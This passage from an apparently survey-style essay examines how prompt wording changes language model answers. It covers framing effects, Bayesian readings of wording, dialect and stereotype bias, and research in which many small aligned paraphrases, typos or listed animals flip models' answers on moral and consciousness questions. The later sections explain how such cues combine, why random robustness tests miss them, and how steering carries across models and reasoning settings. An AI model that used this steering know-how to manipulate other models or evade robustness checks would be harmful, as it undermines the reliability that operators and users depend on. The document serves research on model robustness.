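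Even a small set of wordings can produce opposite answers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) put 138 questions about the ordinary meaning of words to 15 models, in nine variants each. For 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of question and model, the variants produced both possible judgments. Some variants reversed the order of the options or added a negation, so the result also reflects the word and position biases that Huang measured and overstates the effect of paraphrase alone. The study looked for any disagreement within a set, which a test of the steering range must do. Hua and colleagues avoided hand-picking their twelve templates, which suits an estimate of typical performance but leaves the most extreme wording unmeasured.

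## The view that wording carries information a good reader should use

People choose their words for reasons, so a reader can learn something from the wording even when the literal content stays the same. Psychologists who study human decisions use this to explain some changes in answers that the measurement view would attribute to a fault in the scoring or the model. If they are right, a model that ignored wording completely would be discarding evidence. The argument can be stated precisely, and the precise version also limits how far wording should move a reader.

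### Description invariance

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group could accept 400 certain deaths, or take a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both groups had the same options, since 400 people die if 200 of the 600 survive, but people tended to take the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. This is a *framing effect*, a change of decision when the same facts appear in different words.

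Sher and McKenzie's survey *Framing Effects* explains why the result mattered so much. Tversky and Kahneman argued that any theory of rational choice must satisfy *description invariance*, the rule that equivalent descriptions of a problem lead to the same decision. They thought it so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, satisfies it automatically because it scores an option using only the probabilities *p* and outcomes *x*:

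$$U = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

The formula doesn't take wording into account. Whatever value *u* someone puts on lives, the certain option scores the same in both versions, and so does the gamble. A person who strictly prefers one option in the first version and the other in the second can't be following the formula.

### What a choice of words can reveal

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, replied that such a switch is irrational only if the two descriptions are *information equivalent* as well as logically equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice between them gives the listener no information relevant to the decision. In one example from their survey, managers give more money to a research team applying for funds when they read its success rate than when they read the matching failure rate. But people are more likely to mention the success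 rate when a team impresses them overall, so the managers may be responding to a real hint about the team.

A glass at its halfway mark illustrates the reasoning. Sher and McKenzie's work predicts that speakers call it "half full" more often if it held less before, and "half empty" more often if it held more. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that someone has just half filled an empty glass or half emptied a full one. The speaking habits in the second and third columns are invented.

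| Speaker's words | Frequency if just filled | Frequency if just emptied | Reader's probability of "just filled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Half full" | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| "Half empty" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For "half full" it is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.40), or 0.64. In log-odds the rule is a sum, where *w* is the wording:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{filled}\mid w)}{P(\text{emptied}\mid w)} = \log\frac{P(\text{filled})}{P(\text{emptied})} + \log\frac{P(w\mid \text{filled})}{P(w\mid \text{emptied})}$$

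The first term on the right is the reader's opinion before hearing anything, which is zero here. The second is the evidence in the wording, which is log(0.70/0.40), or 0.56, for "half full" and −0.69 for "half empty". The steering range between the two phrases is therefore 1.25 for a reader who makes no mistakes. If the question were how much water the glass holds, the same reader would give the same answer for both phrases, so whether two wordings are information equivalent depends on the question as well as the words.

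The sum also gives a way to check whether a model reacts too strongly. In the incident example, the urgent summary raised the second agent's log-odds of restarting the database by 2.0 compared with the neutral one. Suppose the agent restarts with the same probability that it assigns to a restart being necessary. Its reaction is then correct only if the ratio of urgent to neutral summaries is about 7.4 times (*e* to the power 2.0) as high before incidents that need a restart as before incidents that don't. The company could check this in its records. If it were only twice as high, the urgent wording should have raised the probability of a restart from 0.20 to 0.33, and the agent's 0.65 would be an overreaction.

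People do seem to draw inferences of this kind. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 adults in the United States a report of research that had found girls and boys equally good at mathematics. In one version girls did "just as well as" boys, and in the other boys did "just as well as" girls. The second group named in such a sentence sounds like the standard for the first. A separate test measured how well participants could infer a journalist's private belief from this word order, or predict the word order from the belief. Participants who scored higher on this test were more likely to name the second group as naturally more skilled. The same link appeared in another experiment, which used groups with no stereotype about their mathematical ability.

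These participants had understood the sentence well, but they had learned at most something about its author. The research itself had found no difference. Wording is direct evidence about a speaker, but it is evidence about the world only if the speaker's choice depends on facts that the reader lacks. The dispute is also partly about standards. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point to findings that people often see nothing unreasonable in answering two frames differently, and that arguments for and against description invariance hardly change their minds. These findings give reason to doubt that people accept invariance as a rule, though a model's operator might still want to impose it.

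### A vote under two descriptions

Wang and Zhang (2026) found the largest shift in these experiments, reported in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They asked 82 models to vote for A or B in an imaginary ballot where some voters might die, and gave each model two wordings of the ballot, 20 times each. In the individual wording, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of the voters choose B. The collective wording describes what happens to everyone when A or B has a majority. Models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the individual wording and 68.8% of responses to the collective one.

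Wang and Zhang present the two texts as logically equivalent and support this with a table of outcomes. But read literally, the texts leave different things unsaid.

| Voter's choice and result | Individual wording | Collective wording |
|---|---|---|
| A, with a majority for A | Survives | Not stated |
| A, with a majority for B | Survives | Survives |
| B, with a majority for A | Dies | Dies |
| B, with a majority for B | Not stated | Survives |
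| A, with an exact tie | Survives | Not stated |
| B, with an exact tie | Not stated | Not stated |

The texts agree if the reader assumes that everyone survives unless described as dying. Most people would probably assume that, but only the individual wording guarantees that A is safe. Some of the shift towards B may be a response to the missing guarantee, which is a difference in content.

Even with the gaps filled, the texts may not be information equivalent, because each voter has to guess what the others will do. Suppose all the models had voted in one election. Under the collective wording, B would have won with 77% of the valid votes and nobody would have died. Under the individual wording, B would have received under 5% and everyone who chose it would have died. A voter who cares about the others and correctly predicts how they will react to the text has good reason to choose B in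 the first case and A in the second. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result with people, who played the same game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The original researchers suggested that the name changed what players expected of one another.

Wang and Zhang asked the models only for a letter, so their data can't show whether the models reasoned this way. One exploratory comparison suggests that many didn't. Among responses without visible reasoning, the collective wording raised the share choosing B by 76 percentage points, from 5.4% to 81.1%. Among responses with visible reasoning, it raised the share by 25 points, from 0.3% to 25.4%. If the models had been using the text to predict other voters, more reasoning should not have removed most of the effect.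 This evidence is weak because the two sets of responses may come from different models and the percentages include refusals in the total.

The model families also differed widely. Every valid Claude response chose A under the individual wording and B under the collective one. DeepSeek's responses chose B 25% of the time under the individual wording and only 35% under the collective one, a difference that could be chance. But the experiment used only one pair of texts, so although the reaction to this pair was common across the 82 models tested, it is unclear how much the wording of other pairs would matter.

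### Gains and losses

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, returned to the disease problem and added three scenarios with the same structure, about a reserve fund, storm damage to equipment and a wildfire. All four had a gain version and a loss version. Before choosing, a model could read up to a set number of cards with further details of the two options, such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows the share choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points.

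| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With no cards, every model leaned the way people usually do. The information view can plausibly explain this result. A promise that 200 people will be saved for certain doesn't say what happens to the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean at least 200. The loss version states that 400 will die, which sounds worse. Chandramouli and Gernand note that their two disease versions may not read as exact complements. That pair produced almost all of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o once they had cards. Without the disease scenario, the gap was at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and 3 points for GPT-4o.

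One card describes the outcomes as saved or kept, and another describes the worst case as lost or not saved. If the frame had mattered only because it hinted at something unstated, stating it on the cards should have closed the gap between frames. But gaps of 28 to 66 points remained in Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none.

Even the smaller gaps may exaggerate the improvement. Most of the details on the cards count against the gamble, so they push a model towards the safe option under either wording. With no cards, models already chose that option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording, so the cards narrow the gap mainly by raising the rate under loss wording. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Chandramouli and Gernand estimated that loss wording lowered the log-odds of a safe choice by 2.1 both with no cards and with four, although the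 percentage gap fell from 27 points to 7. The model seems to have been as susceptible to the wording as before, but with a stronger reason to choose the safe option. Part of the drop between no cards and two may also come from the format, since choosing cards added a turn to the conversation.

The exact sentences mattered too. Two paraphrases of each original scenario kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording, yet the no-card gap varied between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. It is hard to see what a speaker could reveal through such differences in wording. Chandramouli and Gernand also describe a 2026 study of high-stakes advice, in which stating the same probability as a gain or a loss changed the type of recommendation in about a third of cases. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals.

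### Models trained to reason

All six of those models answered without a reasoning step. For reasoning models, Chandramouli and Gernand cite *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared 20 models on choices between gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much as someone maximising the expected payoff would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5. The order of the options barely affected the reasoning models, and Ge and colleagues report that these models were also insensitive to gain-loss framing.

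That last result sounds like a direct answer to the disease problem, but the experiment asked something different. One pair of options offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The loss version offers an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. These are different outcomes, since a person who has won 3,500 is 7,000 better off than one who has lost it. Someone maximising the expected payoff should take the gamble in the first version, which is worth 4,000 on average, and the certain loss in the second. Ge and colleagues scored consistency accordingly:

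$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \left| p_{\text{gain}}(x) - \bigl(1 - p_{\text{loss}}(x)\bigr) \right|$$

where *X* is the set of test conditions and *p* is the share of trials in which the model picks a given option. A model scores highest if it reverses its choice whenever gains become losses. In the disease problem, a consistent model would keep its choice. The result therefore shows that reasoning models treat gains and losses symmetrically. It is only indirect evidence that they ignore a change of description.

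The indirect evidence still has some value, because a model that calculates 0.8 × 5,000 and compares it with 3,500 would probably give the same answer if the options were worded differently. Ge and colleagues also compared versions of the same open models and found that training for mathematical reasoning moved them towards calculating expected payoffs. This fits the voting study, where responses with visible reasoning shifted less.

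The text of these gambles states every payoff and probability, so the wording adds no information and a good Bayesian reader should ignore it. The information view is therefore compatible with the finding that the reasoning models, which look most competent, respond least to wording. The conversational models' changes in response to wording are errors even on this view. None of these experiments tested whether reasoning models use wording that does predict an unstated fact, so a model that always ignored wording would pass all of them and still miss the hint in "half full".

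### Comparisons with a correct answer

Arithmetic questions make mistakes easier to identify. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 scenarios in which two people each spend time or money, or do something else countable, and the model must say whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first's. They worded the question neutrally in some prompts and in others asked directly whether one person's total is "more", "less" or "equal". In a further set they added a claim, such as that Person A often spends more, so those prompts are not equivalent to the neutral ones. For each answer, they measured how often a model gave it in cases where it was wrong. The figures below are percentages, for prompts with the question at the end and a one-word reply.

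| Question | GPT-4o-mini: wrong "less" | GPT-4o-mini: wrong "more" | Claude Sonnet 3.7: wrong "less" | Claude Sonnet 3.7: wrong "more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 27 | 69 | 12 | 46 |
| With "more" | 16 | 82 | 47 | 20 |
| With "less" | 83 | 13 | 41 | 31 |
| With "equal" | 45 | 54 | 35 | 17 |

GPT-4o-mini followed the question's wording, but the text contains both totals, and the arithmetic should outweigh any guess. In ordinary conversation, the wording might be a sensible basis for a first guess, since people often ask whether someone spent more because they suspect it.

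Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved differently when the question contained "more". Its wrong "more" answers fell by more than half, and its wrong "less" answers nearly quadrupled. The scoring may be partly responsible. In an example from Shafiei and colleagues, the question asks whether Person A spent more, but the correct label describes Person B relative to Person A. If B spent more, a model that answers about A will say "less" and be marked wrong. They found a related problem in replies that gave reasons and an answer in a fixed format. Models often did the calculation correctly but then stated the result from the other person's side, using the word in the prompt.

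Some of these errors are therefore mistakes about which person the answer describes. When the models reasoned step by step in free text, most of the error rates fell below 30%. Shafiei and colleagues collected the responses in May 2025 from models that are now old, and current models would probably do much better on sums this simple.

### Words that are supposed to change the action

In some messages, a single word changes what is being asked for. Someone who asks an agent to increase a budget "slightly" wants a smaller change than someone who asks for a "drastic" increase, and a model that treated the two requests alike would misread at least one of them. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested ten such words on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had to set the percentage of a job role's working time that goes to innovation, and Tabach ran each prompt 30 times.

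When the prompt didn't state the current level, the model set it to a median of 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", and to 70% for "drastically" and "dramatically". "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly". When the prompt did state the current level, that number often mattered more than the word. From a starting point of 75%, all ten words produced a median of 80%. This is partly reasonable, because there is little room left above 75% and a good reader should take that into account.

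When the level started at 89%, the model's response depended on the word. The four weakest words and "moderately" always produced a small increase. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", the model always replied in text and left the setting unchanged. It took no action in 29 of 30 runs with "dramatically", but in only 2 of 30 with "drastically". In the other 28 "drastically" runs, it usually raised the level to about 91%, close to the maximum.

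Tabach suggests that the model reads "drastically" as "as much as possible", which it can still do when the current level is 89%, while the other strong words call for a large increase that no longer fits. If so, the model is making an inference from wording, and it might be a reasonable one. But few people who write "dramatically" would expect "drastically" to give such a different result. The two words gave the same result when the prompt didn't mention the current level, so someone who reviewed only those cases wouldn't see the difference. Tabach tested one model and didn't compare it with people, who might divide the words in a similar way.

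In the experiment, the same model missed distinctions that a speaker may have intended, such as the one between "slightly" and "somewhat", and acted on one that a speaker probably did not intend. An average measure of sensitivity would hide these opposite faults. On the information view, the model's reactions should match people's reasons for choosing each word, and here they matched only roughly.

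### Inferences a reader should not make

Even a statistically sound inference can be one that a reader should not use. In the best-known case, published in 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models passages in African American English and in standard American English and asked for judgments about the writer. In some tests, the passages had the same meaning. For the African American English passages, the models proposed less prestigious jobs and more often favoured a criminal conviction or a death sentence. The prompts did not mention race. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but had not removed the effect of dialect.

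Dialect carries information about a speaker's background, and a model that predicts text well will learn the associations, true and false, that other writers attach to it. The Bayesian calculation doesn't account for whether an inference is permissible. Someone has to decide beforehand which conclusions are relevant to hiring or sentencing, and learning the statistics of training text doesn't settle that. People can make such judgments, at least in part. In the experiment by Holmes and colleagues, participants who identified the sentences about girls and boys as an influence on their judgment showed a smaller framing effect than the others. This difference did not appear when the sentences compared groups with no stereotype to reject.

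A change of frame can also bring out stereotypes when there is nothing to infer. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) used short stories about two people that leave out the information needed to answer the question, so the correct answer is always "Unknown". Eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters were about twice as biased, on average, when the question was negative as when it was neutral or positive. These are opposite questions, not two wordings of one question, but neither justifies a stereotyped answer. Asking the models to avoid bias lowered the average bias but often left the difference between the frames. Lim and colleagues instead made the model consider the opposite framing and then revise its answer, which cut the difference by 92% on this test.

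The view's other weakness is that the Bayesian calculation works only when speakers' habits connect their words to the facts. A salesman who calls every glass "half full" uses the phrase equally often whatever happened before, so it is no evidence of what happened. A reader who knows this should stay at 0.50, but one who assumes the salesman has the habits of ordinary speakers will move to 0.64, as he wants.

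In the model of persuasion by Dütting and colleagues, the sender picks a framing before learning the facts, so the framing can't be evidence about them, yet it still changes the receiver's initial belief. One possible mechanism they mention is that the receiver updates on meanings that society has given to the framing. The receiver then takes whichever action looks best, so a tiny change in belief near the point of indifference can change the action completely. Drawing information from wording therefore helps a reader with ordinary senders, but it becomes a weakness when the sender knows how the reader will respond. A language model that receives a single message usually has no record of the sender's habits to help it tell which kind of sender wrote the message.

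Text about an unrelated subject is simpler to judge. A story about a fishing trip is equally likely to appear in a message whether or not the database needs a restart, so the evidence term is zero and a good reader's log-odds should not change. If the story changes a model's log-odds anyway, the information view can't justify it.

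## The view that small wording effects can be combined to steer a model

Boix-Adsera and Tessler placed a story much like the fishing trip before a moral question. In the story's six sentences, a woman walks along a path, rests on a bench and goes on her way. The question is whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered "no" with 94% probability. When the researchers paraphrased the story's sentences and left the question unchanged, the model answered "yes" with 99.93% probability. Another set of paraphrases lowered the probability of "yes" to 0.000024%.

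The first two views don't explain this well. The story contains no evidence about the question, so a good reader would ignore its wording, and the change is far too large to be scoring error or random variation. The third view is that each choice of words has a small, stable effect, and that a sender who knows these effects can choose wordings that all shift the reader's answer in the same direction.

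### An additive law for log-odds

A message offers its writer many small choices, such as which paraphrase to use for each sentence. If *s*ᵢ is the option chosen at the *i*-th of *L* places, the additive law is

$$\ell(s) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \beta_i(s_i)$$

where ℓ(*s*) is the log-odds of one answer against the other, β₀ is a baseline and βᵢ(*s*ᵢ) is the effect of the option at place *i*. Each option adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the writer chose elsewhere.

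The law concerns log-odds, so equal effects don't produce equal changes in probability. In the story, the log-odds of "yes" rose from −2.75 to 7.26, an average of 1.67 for each of the six sentences. The table assumes each sentence added exactly that amount.

| Sentences replaced | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.75 | 6% |
| 1 | −1.08 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 3 | 2.26 | 91% |
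| 4 | 3.92 | 98% |
| 5 | 5.59 | 99.6% |
| 6 | 7.26 | 99.93% |

The second and third replacements account for most of the change in probability. Boix-Adsera and Tessler describe individual choices of wording or content, which they call *cues*, as weak. That description doesn't fit well here, since adding 1.67 to the log-odds turns an even chance into 84%.

### The experiments on four kinds of cue

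The main experiments used longer prompts and four kinds of cue, two that change what the prompt contains and two that change only how it is written.

| Cue | Places | Options at each place | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of animals | 10 | 200 | Content |
| Values in a JSON record | 12 | 6 | Content |
| Paraphrases of a story | 20 | 10 | Wording |
| Typing errors in the same story | 20 | 6 | Spelling, capitals, full stops |

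Each cue came before one of three questions: whether the model prefers 5 or 7, the moral question about the five harms, and whether the model is conscious. Sixteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered without reasoning first. The researchers measured 12,000 random prompts for each combination of model, cue and question, or about 2.3 million in total. They calculated the log-odds directly from the model's next-token probabilities, which avoids the run-to-run variation that complicates other studies of wording.

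The researchers tested the additive law on prompts they had kept out of the estimate. It explained a median of 75% of the variance in log-odds between random prompts, and between 54% and 93% in nine combinations out of ten. The figure was lower on average for typing errors and higher for JSON records. At 75%, the typical prediction error is half as large as the spread among random prompts, so the law is a good approximation but not exact.

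On average, the two most opposed prompts that the researchers found for a combination differed in log-odds by about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts. The researchers measured these log-odds rather than predicting them from the formula. With animal lists, the more likely answer reversed for most models and questions. The examples below change only wording or spelling. Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose them as illustrations, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical.

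| Model | Cue | Answer | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Paraphrases | Is conscious | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Paraphrases | Prefers 5 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | Paraphrases | "Yes" to the moral question | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Typing errors | Is conscious | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Typing errors | "Yes" to the moral question | 0.00 | 0.97 |
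| Qwen2.5-7B | Typing errors | Prefers 5 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

Some of the paraphrases are stilted, and a few change a detail, such as turning a weathered bench into a rickety one. In the experiments on benchmark questions, such faults gave a model a legitimate reason to change its answer. They don't here, because the condition of the bench is irrelevant to all three questions.

To check whether one powerful phrase was doing all the work, the researchers computed an effective number of places:

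$$L_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

where *g*ᵢ is the part of the predicted gap between the two opposed prompts that comes from place *i*. The result equals *L* if all places contribute equally and 1 if a single place contributes everything. It was 17.6 out of 20 for the paraphrases that moved Gemma-2-9B on consciousness, and 16.9 out of 20 for the typing errors that moved Qwen3-8B on the moral question. JSON records were the exception. When Qwen3-14B chose between 5 and 7, the effective number was only 4.0 out of 12, because one field held a number from 1 to 6 and accounted for much of the gap. A field that can contain one of the two possible answers is closer to a hint than to an irrelevant detail, so the JSON results for that question are weaker support for the third view than the paraphrase results.

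### Random wording and aligned wording

A simple invented case shows how a model can be steady under random rewording and still have a large steering range. A message has 20 sentences, and each has two possible wordings. One adds 0.35 to the log-odds of "yes" and the other subtracts 0.35. If a writer picks between them at random, most of the effects cancel. Variances of independent choices add, so the standard deviation of the total is

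$$0.35 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 1.57$$

If all 20 choices push the same way, they shift the log-odds by 20 × 0.35, or 7, in either direction, for a steering range of 14. Suppose "yes" starts at a probability of 6%, or −2.75 in log-odds. A message in which every choice favors "yes" raises the log-odds to 4.25, a probability of about 98.6%.

Of about a million versions of this message, only one has every wording choice favouring "yes". The average probability of "yes" across all versions is 12%, and "no" is more likely in 94% of them. A test of random versions would therefore look reassuring, as the test of paraphrases did in the incident example.

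With *n* choices, the random standard deviation grows with the square root of *n*, while the aligned total grows with *n*. The steering range in this two-option case is therefore 2√*n* times the random standard deviation, or 8.9 times when *n* is 20, which is close to the factor of ten in the experiments. Having more than two options at each place would raise the ratio, and departures from the additive law would lower it. Since additivity implies a factor of roughly ten, the experiments mainly show that additivity holds well enough at the extremes to produce it.

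Spreading the same total influence over more choices makes random tests look even better.

| Choices | Effect of each | Random standard deviation | Fully aligned total | Random versions where "yes" is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.35 | 1.57 | ±7 | 1 in 17 |
| 80 | ±0.0875 | 0.78 | ±7 | 1 in 4,400 |

A sender who could only try random versions would find the second message much harder to exploit than the first, but a sender who knew the individual effects could exploit both equally well.

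Published robustness checks mostly test the random case. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models weigh protecting a living subject against other consequences, describes a careful example. One model rewrote each of 285 prompts once, two other models judged the rewrites, and 262 passed. The researchers found no statistically reliable shift in behaviour across the four models tested, but noted that this does not rule out an effect from arbitrary rewording. In *Brittlebench* (2026), which compared several kinds of change to prompts, paraphrases written by a model did comparatively little harm and sometimes improved the scores of open models. Both results are as consistent with the additive law as with the view that wording hardly matters.

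The way researchers choose paraphrases contributes to this. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) notes that studies usually select them for preserved meaning and variety, not for how well they expose weaknesses. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) summarises a 2024 benchmark by Cao and colleagues that gave each request ten manually reviewed paraphrases. Performance varied by up to 45% between equivalent prompts. But even the worst of ten paraphrases is a random draw, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a wording that someone has chosen sentence by sentence.

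### Why the effects might add

The additive law has the same form as Bayes' rule in log-odds, with a starting value plus a term for each piece of evidence. A reader that treated every sentence as independent evidence about the answer would follow the law exactly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* to predict how Llama-3.1-8B changes its answers as a prompt gives more examples of some behaviour. They also altered the model's internal activations, and treated this as changing the starting value. The two influences added up in log-odds, and the predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with the measured ones on held-out data. As in the story about the path, small steps could produce a sudden change near the halfway point. However, later examples counted for less than earlier ones.

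For the law to hold, a cue must also shift the log-odds by about the same amount wherever they start. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested this with hints in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions, each followed by a line stating that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular option was correct. For each model, they used 800 pairs of question and hinted option and ran each prompt 200 or 500 times. The average shift was nearly the same whether the model gave the option a probability of 10% or 90% without the hint. They fitted straight lines to the log-odds with the hint against the log-odds without it, and the slopes were between 0.9 and 1.1, where 1 means a constant shift.

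The shift did vary a good deal between questions. Guo and colleagues describe it as

$$\Delta = \alpha_s + \eta(q, i)$$

where α depends on the source *s*, and η on the question *q* and the hinted option *i*. A question on which the model followed the dog was usually one on which it also followed the friend, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. This suggests that a cue's effect on one question is only a rough guide to its effect on another.

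The models did not weigh these hints as a Bayesian would. If a source picks the correct option out of four with probability *r* and otherwise errs at random, its hint should change the log-odds of the hinted option by log(3*r*/(1 − *r*)). A hint from a source that is right 25% of the time should therefore change nothing, and a hint from a source that is never right should rule the option out. In the two models tested this way, both kinds of hint substantially raised the option's log-odds. Unlike the paraphrased story, these hints name an answer, so they support the form of the law but do not show that irrelevant cues are powerful.

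Work on training data suggests a deeper reason for the additive form. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes that many training examples, each with a slight statistical lean, can together give a model a trait that none of them mentions. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes on that work, start from the hypothesis that the log-probability of a response *r* to a prompt *p*, given a system prompt *s* (the standing instructions placed before it), is close to a product of two vectors:

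$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

Vectors of about 10,000 numbers capture much of the structure in real models. Subtracting the expression for "no" from the one for "yes" gives the log-odds as a linear function of φ(*s*). This linearity is not enough for the additive law, which also requires the vector for a whole text to be close to the sum of contributions from its parts. Boix-Adsera and Tessler leave the mechanism inside the model an open question.

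### Words that act only in combination

Wording effects can't always be additive, because words often depend on each other for their meaning. To measure how much this matters for their cues, Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose two possible animals for each of ten places in a list and tested all 1,024 lists. Across 16 such sets, individual animals explained an average of 87.3% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, and adding interactions between pairs raised this to 96.8%. The pattern was similar for ten sentences with one paraphrase each. The law predicted less accurately when the same animal could appear twice in a list, which never happened in the prompts used to estimate it.

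In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that wording effects were far less orderly in 50 open models. They split the log-odds of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question into terms for single words and for combinations of words. After small changes to the template around the question, most of the large terms changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the answer stayed the same. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" barely affected the term for "lay" and "eggs" (0.62 to 0.61), but the term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

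The two findings are probably compatible. A model has to combine "not" with the other words to answer the egg question, but it doesn't have to combine anything in a story about a walk with anything else to answer a question about harm. In *SPEX* (2025), a method for tracing outputs to inputs, a model that answered from several retrieved documents also depended on a particular combination of them, which scores for single documents would miss. The additive law may therefore describe irrelevant text better than it describes the summary in the incident example, where the second agent needs the words to work out what broke.

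Qin and colleagues also found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive on their measure. This supports the view that sensitivity is shrinking, although the improvement came mainly from terms involving few words, which were already the most stable.

### Models that reason before answering

Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that aligned cues could often still reverse the more likely answer when Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B reasoned first, even though a model that works through the moral question has a chance to notice that the story is irrelevant. They tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning limits of up to 4,096 tokens and GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting. They also report results for four closed models.

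| Model and reasoning effort | Cue | Answer | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, low to high | Animals | Is conscious | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | Animals | Prefers 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | Essay themes | Disagrees with causing the harm | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | Typing errors | "Yes" to the moral question | 0.31 | 0.87 |

Each probability is estimated from 100 new answers that were not used to choose the prompt. This prevents lucky results during selection from biasing the estimate, but 100 answers are too few to measure extreme probabilities precisely. If the true rate of "yes" were 3%, about one in twenty sets of 100 answers would still contain no "yes".

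Only the last row shows an effect without a change of content, and that effect is the smallest of the four, at 2.7 in log-odds. The essay themes given to GPT-5.6 Sol include several that concern harm or rescue, so they may be relevant to a question about causing harm. The evidence that wording alone can reverse a closed reasoning model's answer therefore comes from one model, on one question, at the low reasoning setting. The researchers also concentrated on combinations in which the model's answer already varied between random prompts, so the table can't show how often steering would succeed, only that reasoning does not make it impossible.

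### Transfer between models and shared associations

A sender who knew the effects in one model might be able to use them on another. For each of the 16 models without reasoning, Boix-Adsera and Tessler took the two most opposed prompts and checked whether the other models placed them in the same order. Most pairs of models agreed on the order, especially pairs within the same family. Transfer was reliably better than chance for animal lists and for some of the combinations with paraphrases and JSON records. They do not report significant transfer for typing errors.

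This is a weak test, because two prompts would fall in the same order half the time by chance. A pair of prompts that moved one model by 10 and another by 0.1 would count as a success. The average gap in the second model was generally positive too, but that doesn't mean a prompt that reverses one model's answer will reverse another's.

Any transfer between different models is notable given earlier research on training. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues trained one model on number sequences written by another that preferred owls. The trained model came to prefer owls too, but only when both had started from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effects of log-linear data selection, which Aden-Ali and colleagues studied, do carry over to different models. Syla and Li assume in their notes that the vectors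 ψ for prompts and responses are about the same in every model, which would explain why a lean in one model shows up in others.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that each cue may be weakly correlated with one of the answers, so that models trained on similar text learn similar associations. Some of their prompts fit this explanation. In the list that made Phi-4 most likely to call itself conscious, nine of the ten animals are mammals, compared with one in the opposite list. People tend to consider mammals more conscious than insects or snakes, and text about them probably reflects this. For Claude Sonnet 5 the counts are eight and six, so the same association explains much less. A misspelt word also has no obvious association with a moral judgment, which may be why typing errors transfer poorly.

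If the suggestion is right, each cue carries a tiny amount of evidence, and the model errs in how it adds the cues up. Ten animals that a writer happened to mention might be slight evidence about the subject of the text, but they are no evidence if a sender picked them for their effect, just as "half full" is uninformative when the salesman always uses it. The model adds up the ten cues in both cases.

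### Forced answers, low stakes and certainty

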